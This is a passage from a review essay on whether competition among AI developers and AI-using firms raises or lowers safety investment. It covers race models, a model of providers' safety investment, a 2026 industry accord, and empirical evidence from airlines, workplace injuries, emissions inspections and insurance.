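When the importance of capability (µ) and the enmity between teams (e) both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the chance is 80 percent. If enmity between the two teams is halved, they choose full safety and the risk disappears. Doubling µ has the same effect, because cutting corners then matters less compared with capability.

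Information about the teams' capabilities makes this race more dangerous. If each of the two teams learns only its own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because weaker teams cut safety to compensate. The chance is also 67 percent if both teams know both capabilities, because the leader then takes only as much care as its lead allows.

The game is too simple to predict the probability of a disaster. It assumes that safety reduces a team's score one for one and that each team chooses only once, and it leaves out customers and regulators. It is more useful for showing which changes would make a race safer.

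### Eighteen months or 69

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantitatively models a race between three frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. (Gan is not the Gans whose adoption model appeared earlier.) The dangerous period starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to devote to research into stronger models. A slower developer has learned more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability.

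A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys all three businesses. If no catastrophe occurs, one developer also wins a prize worth as much as the three businesses combined, and arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning it. Developers therefore have two reasons to go faster than they would if they decided jointly. They are competing for the prize, and each bears only a third of the loss it risks by going faster, since the rest falls on its two rivals.

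Gan separates the two by asking how much safer a month of delay would have to make the world before a developer accepted it. For a racing developer, the required cut in the total hazard is:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of developers, r the monthly discount rate, κ how strongly a lead affects the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. With three developers, a discount rate of 0.25 percent, a κ of 7.5 percent and a π of one half, the first term is 0.75 percent and the second 7.5 percent, for a total of about 8.3 percent. Developers deciding jointly would accept the delay for a cut of only 0.25 percent, because one of them wins the prize however fast they move.

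Gan then removes each force in turn. The table shows the length of the dangerous period and the probability of a catastrophe during it. The 37-month figure follows from the paper's formula for arrival dates.

| | Speed improves the odds of the prize | A lottery decides the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer counts a third of the loss it threatens | 18 months, 75% | 55 months, 12% |
| Each developer counts all of it | 37 months, 33% | 69 months, 6% |

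A common rule that set one research share for all three developers to maximize their joint profit would also produce the 69 months. Compared with the race, the rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest accounts for 63 of those points (91 percent) if it is done first, but only 27 (39 percent) if it is done second. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A developer that bears only a third of the loss will accept three times as much danger for any private gain, including better odds of winning the prize.

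### What the 18 months assume

Gan's model takes the 18 months and the 75 percent probability of catastrophe as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, then chooses the κ that makes them do so. The model therefore shows how much a lead would have to matter to explain a race that fast, but it can't show that developers are racing.

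With that κ, a developer one year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time instead of 33 percent. If a lead matters half as much, the developers take 29 months and the probability of catastrophe falls to 49 percent. Askell and colleagues' doubts about first-mover advantage are therefore a reason to expect a slower race.

The model also assumes a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed. If that probability is 25 percent instead, a common rule lowers the risk to about 4 percent, and the contest accounts for 69 percent of the difference when it is removed first and 20 percent when it is removed second. If the probability at full speed is below about 12 percent, the model can't reproduce the assumed race, because developers would use more than half their computing power for research even without a contest.

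The common rule nearly halts research. It lets developers spend 0.06 percent of their computing power on research, while their total computing power keeps doubling every six months. By month 69 they would have about 2,900 times their initial computing power. The model assumes this growth, but investors might not pay for it if research had almost stopped. A rule that could delay arrival by at most 12 months seems more realistic. It would lengthen the period to 30 months and lower the probability of catastrophe to 47 percent.

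Gan also fixes the share of computing power that goes to safety research at 5 percent. Developers in this model give up safety only by going faster, so the model can't show whether competition would make them cut that share.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of five AI developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta) and the AI chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns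 day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race, because each developer gains as much as before from going faster. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering turning the accord into binding regulation. Binding rules would make the audits compulsory but leave each company free to choose its speed.

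Audits could still make the race safer. If they led every developer to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, developers would respond by racing faster, raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent. The probability of catastrophe would still fall from 75 to about 54 percent. With the same safety share under a common rule, it would fall to about 4 percent. Gan doesn't estimate whether the accord's audits would raise the safety share that much, or at all.

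A promise by one developer to slow down wouldn't achieve much in the model either. If one of the three alone adopted the common rule's research share, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would be 57 percent. Gan concludes that a voluntary promise about speed wouldn't hold, because each developer would gain by breaking it. But the developers in his model choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't punish a rival that breaks its promise.

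### When racing persists

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can at any time change how fast they develop their capabilities, while knowledge about safety advances at a fixed pace. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

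In an invented example, a firm's full-speed research raises its own profit by 40 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 30 percent. Safety knowledge advances at half of full speed. Each firm's profit grows by 10 percent a year if both race and by 5 percent if both keep pace with safety knowledge. The yearly risk of disaster is constant whenever a firm's research is ahead of safety knowledge.

| Yearly risk of disaster when ahead of safety | What happens between two firms that start level with safety |
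|---|---|
| Below 5% | They race, because the extra growth is worth the risk to both |
| 5% to 20% | They may race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 20% | They can keep pace with safety, and always racing no longer makes sense |

The 20 percent is the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing to the safe pace while its rival keeps racing. In the middle range, both firms would earn more if they both kept to the safe pace, but neither wants to slow down if it expects the other to race, so the race can persist.

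Whether they can end it depends partly on how soon each would notice the other cheating. Developers often have stronger models internally than the ones they sell. Suppose the firms discount future profits at 15 percent a year. At a 10 percent yearly risk of disaster, restraint can last if each firm would learn of its rival's hidden progress within about three years and four months. At a 6 percent risk, they would need to learn of it within about eight months. Above 20 percent, restraint can last however long detection takes.

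In apparent contrast, Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes a race more dangerous. In their model, each team chooses only once, so information only helps it judge how much safety it can give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep observing each other, so information also lets a firm respond when its rival speeds up. Unless a single breakthrough would decide the race, Fudenberg and Koh's account is more plausible for frontier developers, because they release models repeatedly and can change their plans.

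Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could help by revealing progress that a developer hasn't released. The accord's audits might do the same if rivals could see the results, but the accord doesn't require companies to publish them.

Fudenberg and Koh's model may make restraint look easier than it is, because it assumes that safety knowledge advances whether or not anyone invests in it. Their example also assumes that the firms' AI capabilities start level with safety knowledge. If AI is already far more capable than anyone knows how to make safe, the leader loses more by waiting and may prefer to keep racing.

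### Firms that buy a model and sell to customers

Most firms that use AI aren't trying to build a more powerful one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market with no prize for being first, in which a provider sells access to its AI to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. The AI lowers the firms' costs, but its errors damage their reputations or lead to fines. A firm can prevent some errors by collecting more data and training the AI further.

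A firm's cost for each unit it sells is:

a + b / S^β

The safety level, S, is measured as the amount of useful training data, which is the firm's own data, k, plus the part of the provider's safety data that helps with the firm's task. In the model, a is the cost that would remain even with perfect training, b is the cost of errors that training can reduce, and β is how quickly more data reduces them.

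Let A be the profit a firm loses when its unit cost rises by one, and λ the price of one more unit of data. The firm chooses k to minimize A × b / S^β + λ × k. One more unit of data lowers the first term by β × A × b / S^(β+1) and adds λ to the second. The firm stops when these are equal, so its target is:

S = (β × A × b / λ)^(1/(1+β))

If the provider's data already reaches this level, the firm adds no data. If β is 1, the target is the square root of A × b / λ.

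The same formula gives the best level for the industry or the whole market if A measures the industry's or market's gains instead of one firm's. A depends on the number of firms, m, and on how easily customers can substitute one firm's product for another's, γ, which runs from 0 to 1. The table gives A as a multiple of a firm's normal output, with four firms and a γ of 0.5.

| Whose gains count | A | Value |
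|---|---|---|
| One firm | 2(2 + γ(m − 2)) / [(2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1))] | 1.143 |
| The whole industry | 2 / (2 + γ(m − 1)) | 0.571 |
| The industry and its customers (market welfare) | (3 + γ(m − 1)) / (2 + γ(m − 1)) | 1.286 |

Firms aim for a safety level about 41 percent above the one that maximizes industry profit, because the firm's A is twice the industry's and √2 is about 1.41. Their target is about 6 percent below the level that maximizes market welfare, because √(1.143 / 1.286) is about 0.94.

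Suppose that each firm sells a million units, and one of them prevents errors and so lowers its unit cost by a cent. It earns about $11,400 more, half of it at the expense of its three rivals, which lose about $1,900 each. Customers gain about $7,100, mainly from lower prices. Because the firm ignores its rivals' losses, it spends more on prevention than would maximize the industry's total profit. But it also ignores its customers' gains, which are larger than those losses, so it spends less than would be best for firms and customers together.

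These percentages are for the total safety level and assume that the provider's contribution is fixed and low. If the level that is best for the industry is 100, firms aim for 141 and market welfare is highest at 150. If the provider supplies 20, each firm adds 121.

More competition doesn't always increase safety. When the four firms' products are closer substitutes (γ = 0.8), firms set safety targets about 5 percent above the level that is best for market welfare. But going from two firms to four at γ = 0.5 lowers each firm's target by about 13 percent, because each firm has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of preventing errors. Tsoy shows that competing firms spend more on safety than they would if they coordinated to maximize joint profit, not that adding a competitor increases safety.

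### Why the provider may underinvest

When the provider makes its model safer, all the firms that use it benefit. Each firm negotiates its own access fee with the provider, so the provider gets only part of what each firm saves. A firm that offered to pay more for a safer model would also be paying to make its rivals' products safer.

Suppose the provider serves four firms and captures half of each firm's savings through a flat subscription. Suppose also that the useful part of its safety data grows with the square root of the amount it collects. As long as the firms also collect data themselves, the provider collects only a quarter as much as would be best for the industry. The firms make up the shortfall, up to their own safety target, but all four then pay for work the provider could have done once. If the provider could cheaply raise safety beyond that target, its underinvestment would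 also leave customers with a less safe product.

In Tsoy's model, if a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match and safety doesn't change. A minimum safety standard works better, assuming perfect enforcement, but a very strict one could make firms give up the AI or drive the provider out of the market.

### How much of the loss the firm bears

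Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors, such as bad advice, but not catastrophes. Its main results also assume that all firms are alike. Most importantly, its measure of market welfare leaves out direct harm to customers, so the 6 percent shortfall is an underestimate if customers bear uncompensated losses.

An appendix to the paper gives a formula that includes that harm. Under this formula, assuming safety work can prevent all the harm equally well, the four firms' shortfall depends on how much of the loss they bear.

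| Share of the loss from errors that the firm bears | Firm's safety target compared with the best level |
|---|---|
| All | 6% below |
| Half | 29% below |
| One-fifth | 54% below |

The hypothetical insurer bears a fifth of the losses from its claims agent, so it would aim for less than half the best level of safety. Competition doesn't cause most of that shortfall, since the insurer would have too little reason to check the agent even without rivals.

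When the harm that safety work can't prevent is large enough, it lowers the best level of safety investment, and selling less of the product might help customers more. This is because preventing other errors makes the product cheaper, so people buy more of it and suffer more of the harm that remains.

The share of the loss that a firm bears depends partly on what customers can see. If a chatbot misstates the cancellation terms, a traveler may complain, demand a refund or book elsewhere next time, but only after discovering the error. Askell and colleagues warn that buyers often can't judge how safe complex AI systems are, which weakens the market pressure that Tsoy's model relies on.

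### A bank and a frontier developer

Tsoy's model also assumes that AI doesn't let one firm drive its competitors out of the market. In the race models, firms lose a lot by slowing down because being first is so valuable. A bank that uses AI and a developer that builds it face different situations on all of these points.

| | A bank using AI | A frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the loss? | The bank, for fraud and bad loans, but applicants, for wrongful refusals | Everyone, if there is a catastrophe |
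| Can customers see how safe it is? | They notice a wrong balance but rarely an unfair refusal | They can judge everyday errors but not the risk of a catastrophe |
| Does being first win the market? | Rarely | Possibly, if a lead is hard to catch |

Tsoy's model fits the bank better because the bank's rivals can buy similar AI, and few customers would switch banks to get a chatbot six months sooner. Where the bank bears the losses from its own mistakes, competition gives it a reason to prevent them. It has much less reason to check whether its AI wrongly refuses loans, since the people it refuses may never learn why. Banks could end up in something closer to a race if the first to approve mortgages in seconds kept those borrowers for decades.

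The race models fit a frontier developer better when the danger is a catastrophe. But the developer is also the provider in Tsoy's model, selling to banks and travel agencies that want fewer everyday errors. It could spend heavily on making its chatbot polite and accurate while racing toward more dangerous capabilities, so a good record on everyday errors is weak evidence that a developer is careful about catastrophes.

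Larger fines would make the bank bear more of the loss from wrongful refusals, which raises its safety target in Tsoy's model. The threat of fines after a catastrophe would do less to restrain a developer, because a developer can't pay more than it owns and, in Gan's model, the catastrophe has already destroyed its business.

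## Evidence on competition, financial pressure and safety

In the models above, competition gives some firms a reason to prevent errors and others a reason to race. AI is too new for data to show which effect is larger, but economists have measured safety under pressure in airlines, factories, mines and car inspection. Rivals can affect safety by giving customers somewhere else to go and by leaving a firm with less money to spend. Most studies measure only one of these, so a finding that airlines short of money have more accidents doesn't show that airlines with many rivals do.

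### Airlines with thin profits

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accident records of 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins (profit before interest and taxes, as a share of revenue) in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin avoids mistaking a fall in profits caused by a crash for a cause of the crash. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with about 7 percent fewer accidents (3.17 instead of 3.42 per million departures).

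Across airlines, the link between profitability and safety is weak enough that chance could explain it. The estimated link became stronger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years. This counts against the idea that the link exists simply because some airlines have good managers who both make money and keep planes safe.

The link also seems to depend on carrier size. For small carriers, the estimates imply that a 7.6-point fall in the margin raises accidents by roughly a fifth. The largest carriers showed no clear effect, though the data are too limited to prove that the groups differ. Rose suggests that large airlines can borrow more easily, or that regulators watch them more closely.

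A later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, however, found that airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News. Every 10 percent deviation from the profit goal was associated with a 7 percent lower chance of an accident. Rose's main model could not have shown this pattern because it assumes that safety changes steadily with profit.

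### Debt, cash and injuries at work

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) linked injury records from individual US workplaces to their parent companies' accounts for 2002 to 2009. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation, its workplaces had 5.6 percent more injuries the next year. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5 percent.

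Debt could be a symptom of something else, such as bad management, so Cohn and Wardlaw also looked at three events that changed some companies' cash but not others'. These were a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the start of the financial crisis, and large swings in the oil price. The results imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow lowers the injury rate by 8 to 12 percent. Cohn and Wardlaw can't rule out a hidden cause, but it would have to produce the same pattern in three unrelated events.

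Cohn and Wardlaw cite an earlier study with contrary evidence, in which companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. They point out that its sample was small and that a company can cut safety spending in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule. A later paper, *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023), supports their view. It finds that workplaces became less safe when a company broke the terms of a loan and its lenders gained more control over it.

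Cohn and Wardlaw think safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. The benefits of checking an AI's output are also slow to arrive and hard to measure. They note that companies don't generally track what they spend on safety, so Cohn and Wardlaw had to study injuries instead. Anyone studying AI monitoring would have the same problem.

More money doesn't always make work safer. When metal prices rise, a mine has more cash, but it also loses more by stopping to fix a hazard. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that price rises substantially increased injuries and safety violations at US metal mines, while shocks that gave mines more cash without making their output more valuable lowered injury rates. The AI boom looks more like a rise in metal prices than a cash windfall. Investors have given the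 leading developers a great deal of money, but the developers also lose more from each idle week, so their wealth is little reason to expect them to be careful.

### Just meeting the forecast

Profitable companies can be under pressure too. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared US companies that met or just beat stock analysts' profit forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. In the raw figures for 2002 to 2011, reported by the trade publication OHS Insider, about one worker in 24 was injured each year at companies that met or just beat forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others.

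That is a difference of about 12 percent. Lack of money is a poor explanation for it, since companies that missed their forecasts had fewer injuries. The extra injuries coincided with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision. The comparison may understate the effect of pressure, because some of the companies that missed their forecasts had presumably pushed their staff just as hard.

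*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel's summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that the link was weaker in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation, and at companies with many government contracts. Governments often refuse bids from companies with poor safety records. These comparisons fit well with the explanation that higher costs made companies more careful, but they don't prove it.

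Analysts set the earnings targets that companies try to meet, but they may also improve safety by asking about it. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds fewer injuries at companies followed by more analysts, and more discussion of safety on those companies' earnings calls.

### Inspectors who want repeat customers

The best evidence on how the number of rivals affects firms' behavior comes from vehicle emissions tests in New York State. The state fixes the price of a test, so private stations can't compete on price. They make much more from repairs than from tests, and a driver whose car fails is 11 percent less likely to return the next year. Drivers want their cars to pass, and the pollution mostly affects other people.

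Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analyzed 28 million of these tests at 11,423 stations. Each additional station within a fifth of a mile was associated with a pass rate about 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points higher. About 7 percent of cars fail, so each additional station corresponds to a pass for roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed.

Other patterns in the data suggest cheating rather than cleaner cars. Stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient near other stations. The effect of competition was strongest for cars built before 2001, whose tests are easier to manipulate, and close to zero for newer ones. Stations in their first year responded to competition about four times as strongly as established stations.

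One in 100 is a modest effect compared with the fraud in studies of older emissions tests cited by Bennett and colleagues, where stations fraudulently passed 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should have failed. If fraud was similarly common in New York, most of it came from letting car owners choose their own inspector, and additional competitors made it somewhat worse. The first competitor mattered about three times as much as the average one, so even a market with two stations had most of the problem.

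Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a similar result for carmakers, which cheated more on emissions where competition was fiercer.

A close parallel in AI is outside auditing, which the White House Accord asks developers to arrange themselves. An auditor who fails a developer's controls may lose the client to a more lenient firm. Competition among auditors could therefore weaken audits, even if competition among banks improves their chatbots.

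### Why flying still got safer

In 1978, the United States began letting airlines compete by setting their own fares and choosing their own routes. Rose (1991) reports in *Fear of Flying?* that the accident rate was 54 percent lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. But accidents had already been falling, and the later rates were about what the trend from 1955 to 1977 would have predicted. The record is good evidence that competition did not make flying much more dangerous, but only weak evidence that it made flying safer.

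Airline accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71 percent between the 1970s and the first half of the 1980s, whereas skimping on maintenance should have increased them. A study of 42 jet engines found that airlines were waiting longer between repair shop visits but that the engines were no more likely to shut down. Some of the earlier maintenance was apparently unnecessary, so a firm that spends less on checking its AI isn't always taking more risk.

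New airlines are the weak point in this good record. Barnett and Higgins (1989) conclude in *Airline Safety* that deregulation probably kept flying from becoming even safer, because it brought new airlines into the market. According to their figures for 1979 to 1986, as reported by Rose, a passenger's risk of dying on a flight was one in 870,000 on new airlines and one in 11.8 million on established ones. However, the figure for new airlines is based on only three fatal accidents, and studies that count all accidents mostly find new airlines no worse than established ones.

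Airline deregulation also left the safety rules in place. At about the same time, the Federal Aviation Administration tightened its rules for small commuter airlines, and passenger deaths per trip on those airlines fell by more than half. The American record therefore shows that competition and safety can increase together under a strict safety regulator. It is much weaker evidence about an industry whose safety rules are mostly voluntary.

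Cheaper airline tickets probably also saved lives by leading people to fly instead of drive. One estimate was that this prevented 1,700 road deaths a year. Rose thought that figure implausibly high, but even a fifth of it would exceed the number of passengers killed on US airlines in any of the previous ten years. Similarly, an AI claims agent that makes mistakes can still be an improvement if the tired handlers it replaces made more of them.

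### What the buyer could see

| What changed | Where | What happened | What the buyer could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits fell | US airlines (Rose) | More accidents, mainly at small carriers | Very little before a crash |
| Debt rose or cash fell | US workplaces (Cohn and Wardlaw) | More injuries | Customers very little, workers some of the hazards |
| A profit target was just within reach | US workplaces (Caskey and Ozel) | About 12% more injuries | The same |
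| More rivals opened nearby | New York inspection stations (Bennett and colleagues) | More cars passed that should have failed | The result, which the buyer wanted to be lenient |
| Airlines could compete on fares and routes | US airlines after 1978 (Rose) | Accidents kept falling | Very little before a crash |

The evidence fairly consistently shows that financial pressure harms safety, although higher prices can harm it too. In the evidence on competition, the effect on safety depends on what customers want. Drivers wanted a lenient test, and competing firms gave them one. Airline passengers want safety, but they can't judge an airline's maintenance when they book, so their preferences matter mostly after a crash. Rose describes a study in which crashes had almost no effect on an airline's bookings before deregulation. After deregulation, an airline that had a crash lost the equivalent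 of 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic, perhaps because passengers had more alternatives. That estimate is based on only 13 crashes and is barely distinguishable from chance.

For the hypothetical insurer, competition should help least when whoever chooses the insurer benefits from a lax check. For example, a broker paid by commission may send applicants to the insurer whose AI check has the fewest questions.

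### A laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), online participants played companies developing a technology, each matched with one rival. The analysis covers 338 participants. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players won 50 each.

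A winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but the players did not. People's general taste for risk didn't predict their choices either.

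The maximum chance of loss may have mattered so little because the rules make even a tiny lead valuable. In a nine-round race where both players always choose safety, each gets 59 points. A player who chooses unsafe development once, against a rival who never does, wins by half a step and has about 110 points at stake. With a maximum of 60 percent, the chance of losing them is one-ninth of that, or about 7 percent, so the player can expect about 103 points. With a maximum of 90 percent, the expected score is still 99, so even a severe penalty hardly reduces the incentive to take one risk.

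After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. Players who were level with a rival and had just played safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing unsafe next if the rival had chosen unsafe. That is equivalent to a rise in probability from 50 to 65 percent.

The paper's title refers to falling behind, but the evidence for that effect is less secure than the evidence that players match a rival's risks. When both players had just played safe, those who were behind chose unsafe development more often, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. When a player had just taken a risk and the rival hadn't, the estimates point slightly the other way, with leaders more likely to take another risk.

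Every player had exactly one rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition makes people act less safely. That would require a comparison group of players who developed the technology without a rival, and ideally another of players with several rivals. The setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas many AI failures hurt customers or the public. People playing for points online may also behave differently from a board of directors.

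The survey results on AI controls discussed earlier don't separate firms with many close rivals from firms with few, so they can't show whether competition weakens those controls. Future surveys could ask managers when they had planned to launch an AI system, when they launched it and which tests they dropped. Researchers could then check whether a rival had launched in between. This would be better than asking managers whether a rival made them deploy sooner, because a manager whose system failed has a reason to blame the competition.

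### Developers that slowed down

Developers' behavior during a race is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it involves real money. OpenAI paused frontier training from September 20 to October 1, 2026, and Anthropic banned live internet access in its internal evaluations. Both decisions required sacrifices. Anthropic, for instance, presumably can't test as realistically how its agents behave on the web. A developer that cared only about speed would have avoided such sacrifices if it could.

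Both pauses also followed incidents, when doing nothing could have been worse for the developers than pausing. Another break-in would have brought lawsuits, angry customers and perhaps new laws. The pauses therefore show that developers will give up some speed once a danger has become obvious and embarrassing, but not that they will do so before it has caused an incident. That is a harder test, and it matters more when the danger is a catastrophe.

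The pause also lasted only 11 days, about 2 percent of the 18-month dangerous period in Gan's model. A developer may lose less than 11 days of progress if its researchers spend the time on other work. It would be stronger evidence if a developer delayed a finished model because of its own test results in a month when a rival released one.

Written commitments have also become more common. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated a framework for managing the risks of their most capable models, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report says most such efforts remain voluntary. Companies can presumably rewrite their frameworks when a rival gets ahead, so it would be useful to know how often a framework has stopped a release.

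### Lawsuits and insurance

The results on workers' compensation suggest that firms take more care when harm costs them more. Lawsuits could have the same effect on firms' use of AI, but only if the expected payouts are large enough. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its website chatbot's wrong advice about refunds and ordered it to pay a customer about 800 Canadian dollars. But if only one customer in a thousand sued over such a mistake, the airline's expected cost would be less than a dollar per mistake, too little to pay for someone to check the answers.

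Insurance can strengthen or weaken the effect of liability. Suppose a travel agency's chatbot causes $100,000 of losses a year, and $40,000 of checking would halve them. An uninsured agency that has to pay for the losses will spend the $40,000 because it saves $50,000. If an insurer covers everything for a fixed premium, the agency has no financial reason to check. If the insurer takes $45,000 off the premium for proof of regular checks, the agency again has a financial reason to check.

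*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes insurers that have inspected the firms they cover, paid for safety research and refused to cover careless firms. Others have charged too little to win business, or encouraged firms to comply only on paper. Trout expects insurance to improve safety least for small accidents involving a firm's own products, where the firm's customers already punish mistakes, and most for rare catastrophes that harm outsiders.

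Trout proposes that frontier developers be required to buy catastrophe insurance from one specialized insurer, preferably one they own jointly. A single insurer would have no rivals, so it wouldn't face the pressure to compete through laxer checks that the New York inspection stations faced. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company didn't fund the research.

Some insurers are instead excluding AI-related losses from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, drafted optional exclusions for generative AI for use from January 2026. An exclusion makes the firm bear its own losses, which gives a solvent firm more reason to check its AI systems. It also removes an outsider that might have asked to see the firm's logs. If the firm is too poor to pay, its victims get nothing and the exclusion gives it little more reason to be careful.

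### The EU's duties on firms that use AI

The European Union's AI Act regulates monitoring more directly. A firm that uses a high-risk AI system must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it runs and keep its logs for at least six months. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. As passed in 2024, the Act was to apply these duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses like these.

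Whichever date applies, it is too early to know what firms will spend to comply. No one appears to have measured how lawsuits and insurance terms affect AI monitoring budgets. Firms may prepare long before a legal deadline, but they may do so by writing documents instead of hiring reviewers.

Researchers could use the Act's list of high-risk uses to test whether its duties lead insurers to check AI-assisted prices more. The list covers the pricing of health insurance but not of car insurance, and many insurers sell both. Researchers could measure how many hours staff at those insurers spend checking every thousand AI-assisted prices for each type of insurance, before and after the duties begin. If checking increased for health insurance and stayed the same for car insurance, the law would be the likely reason.
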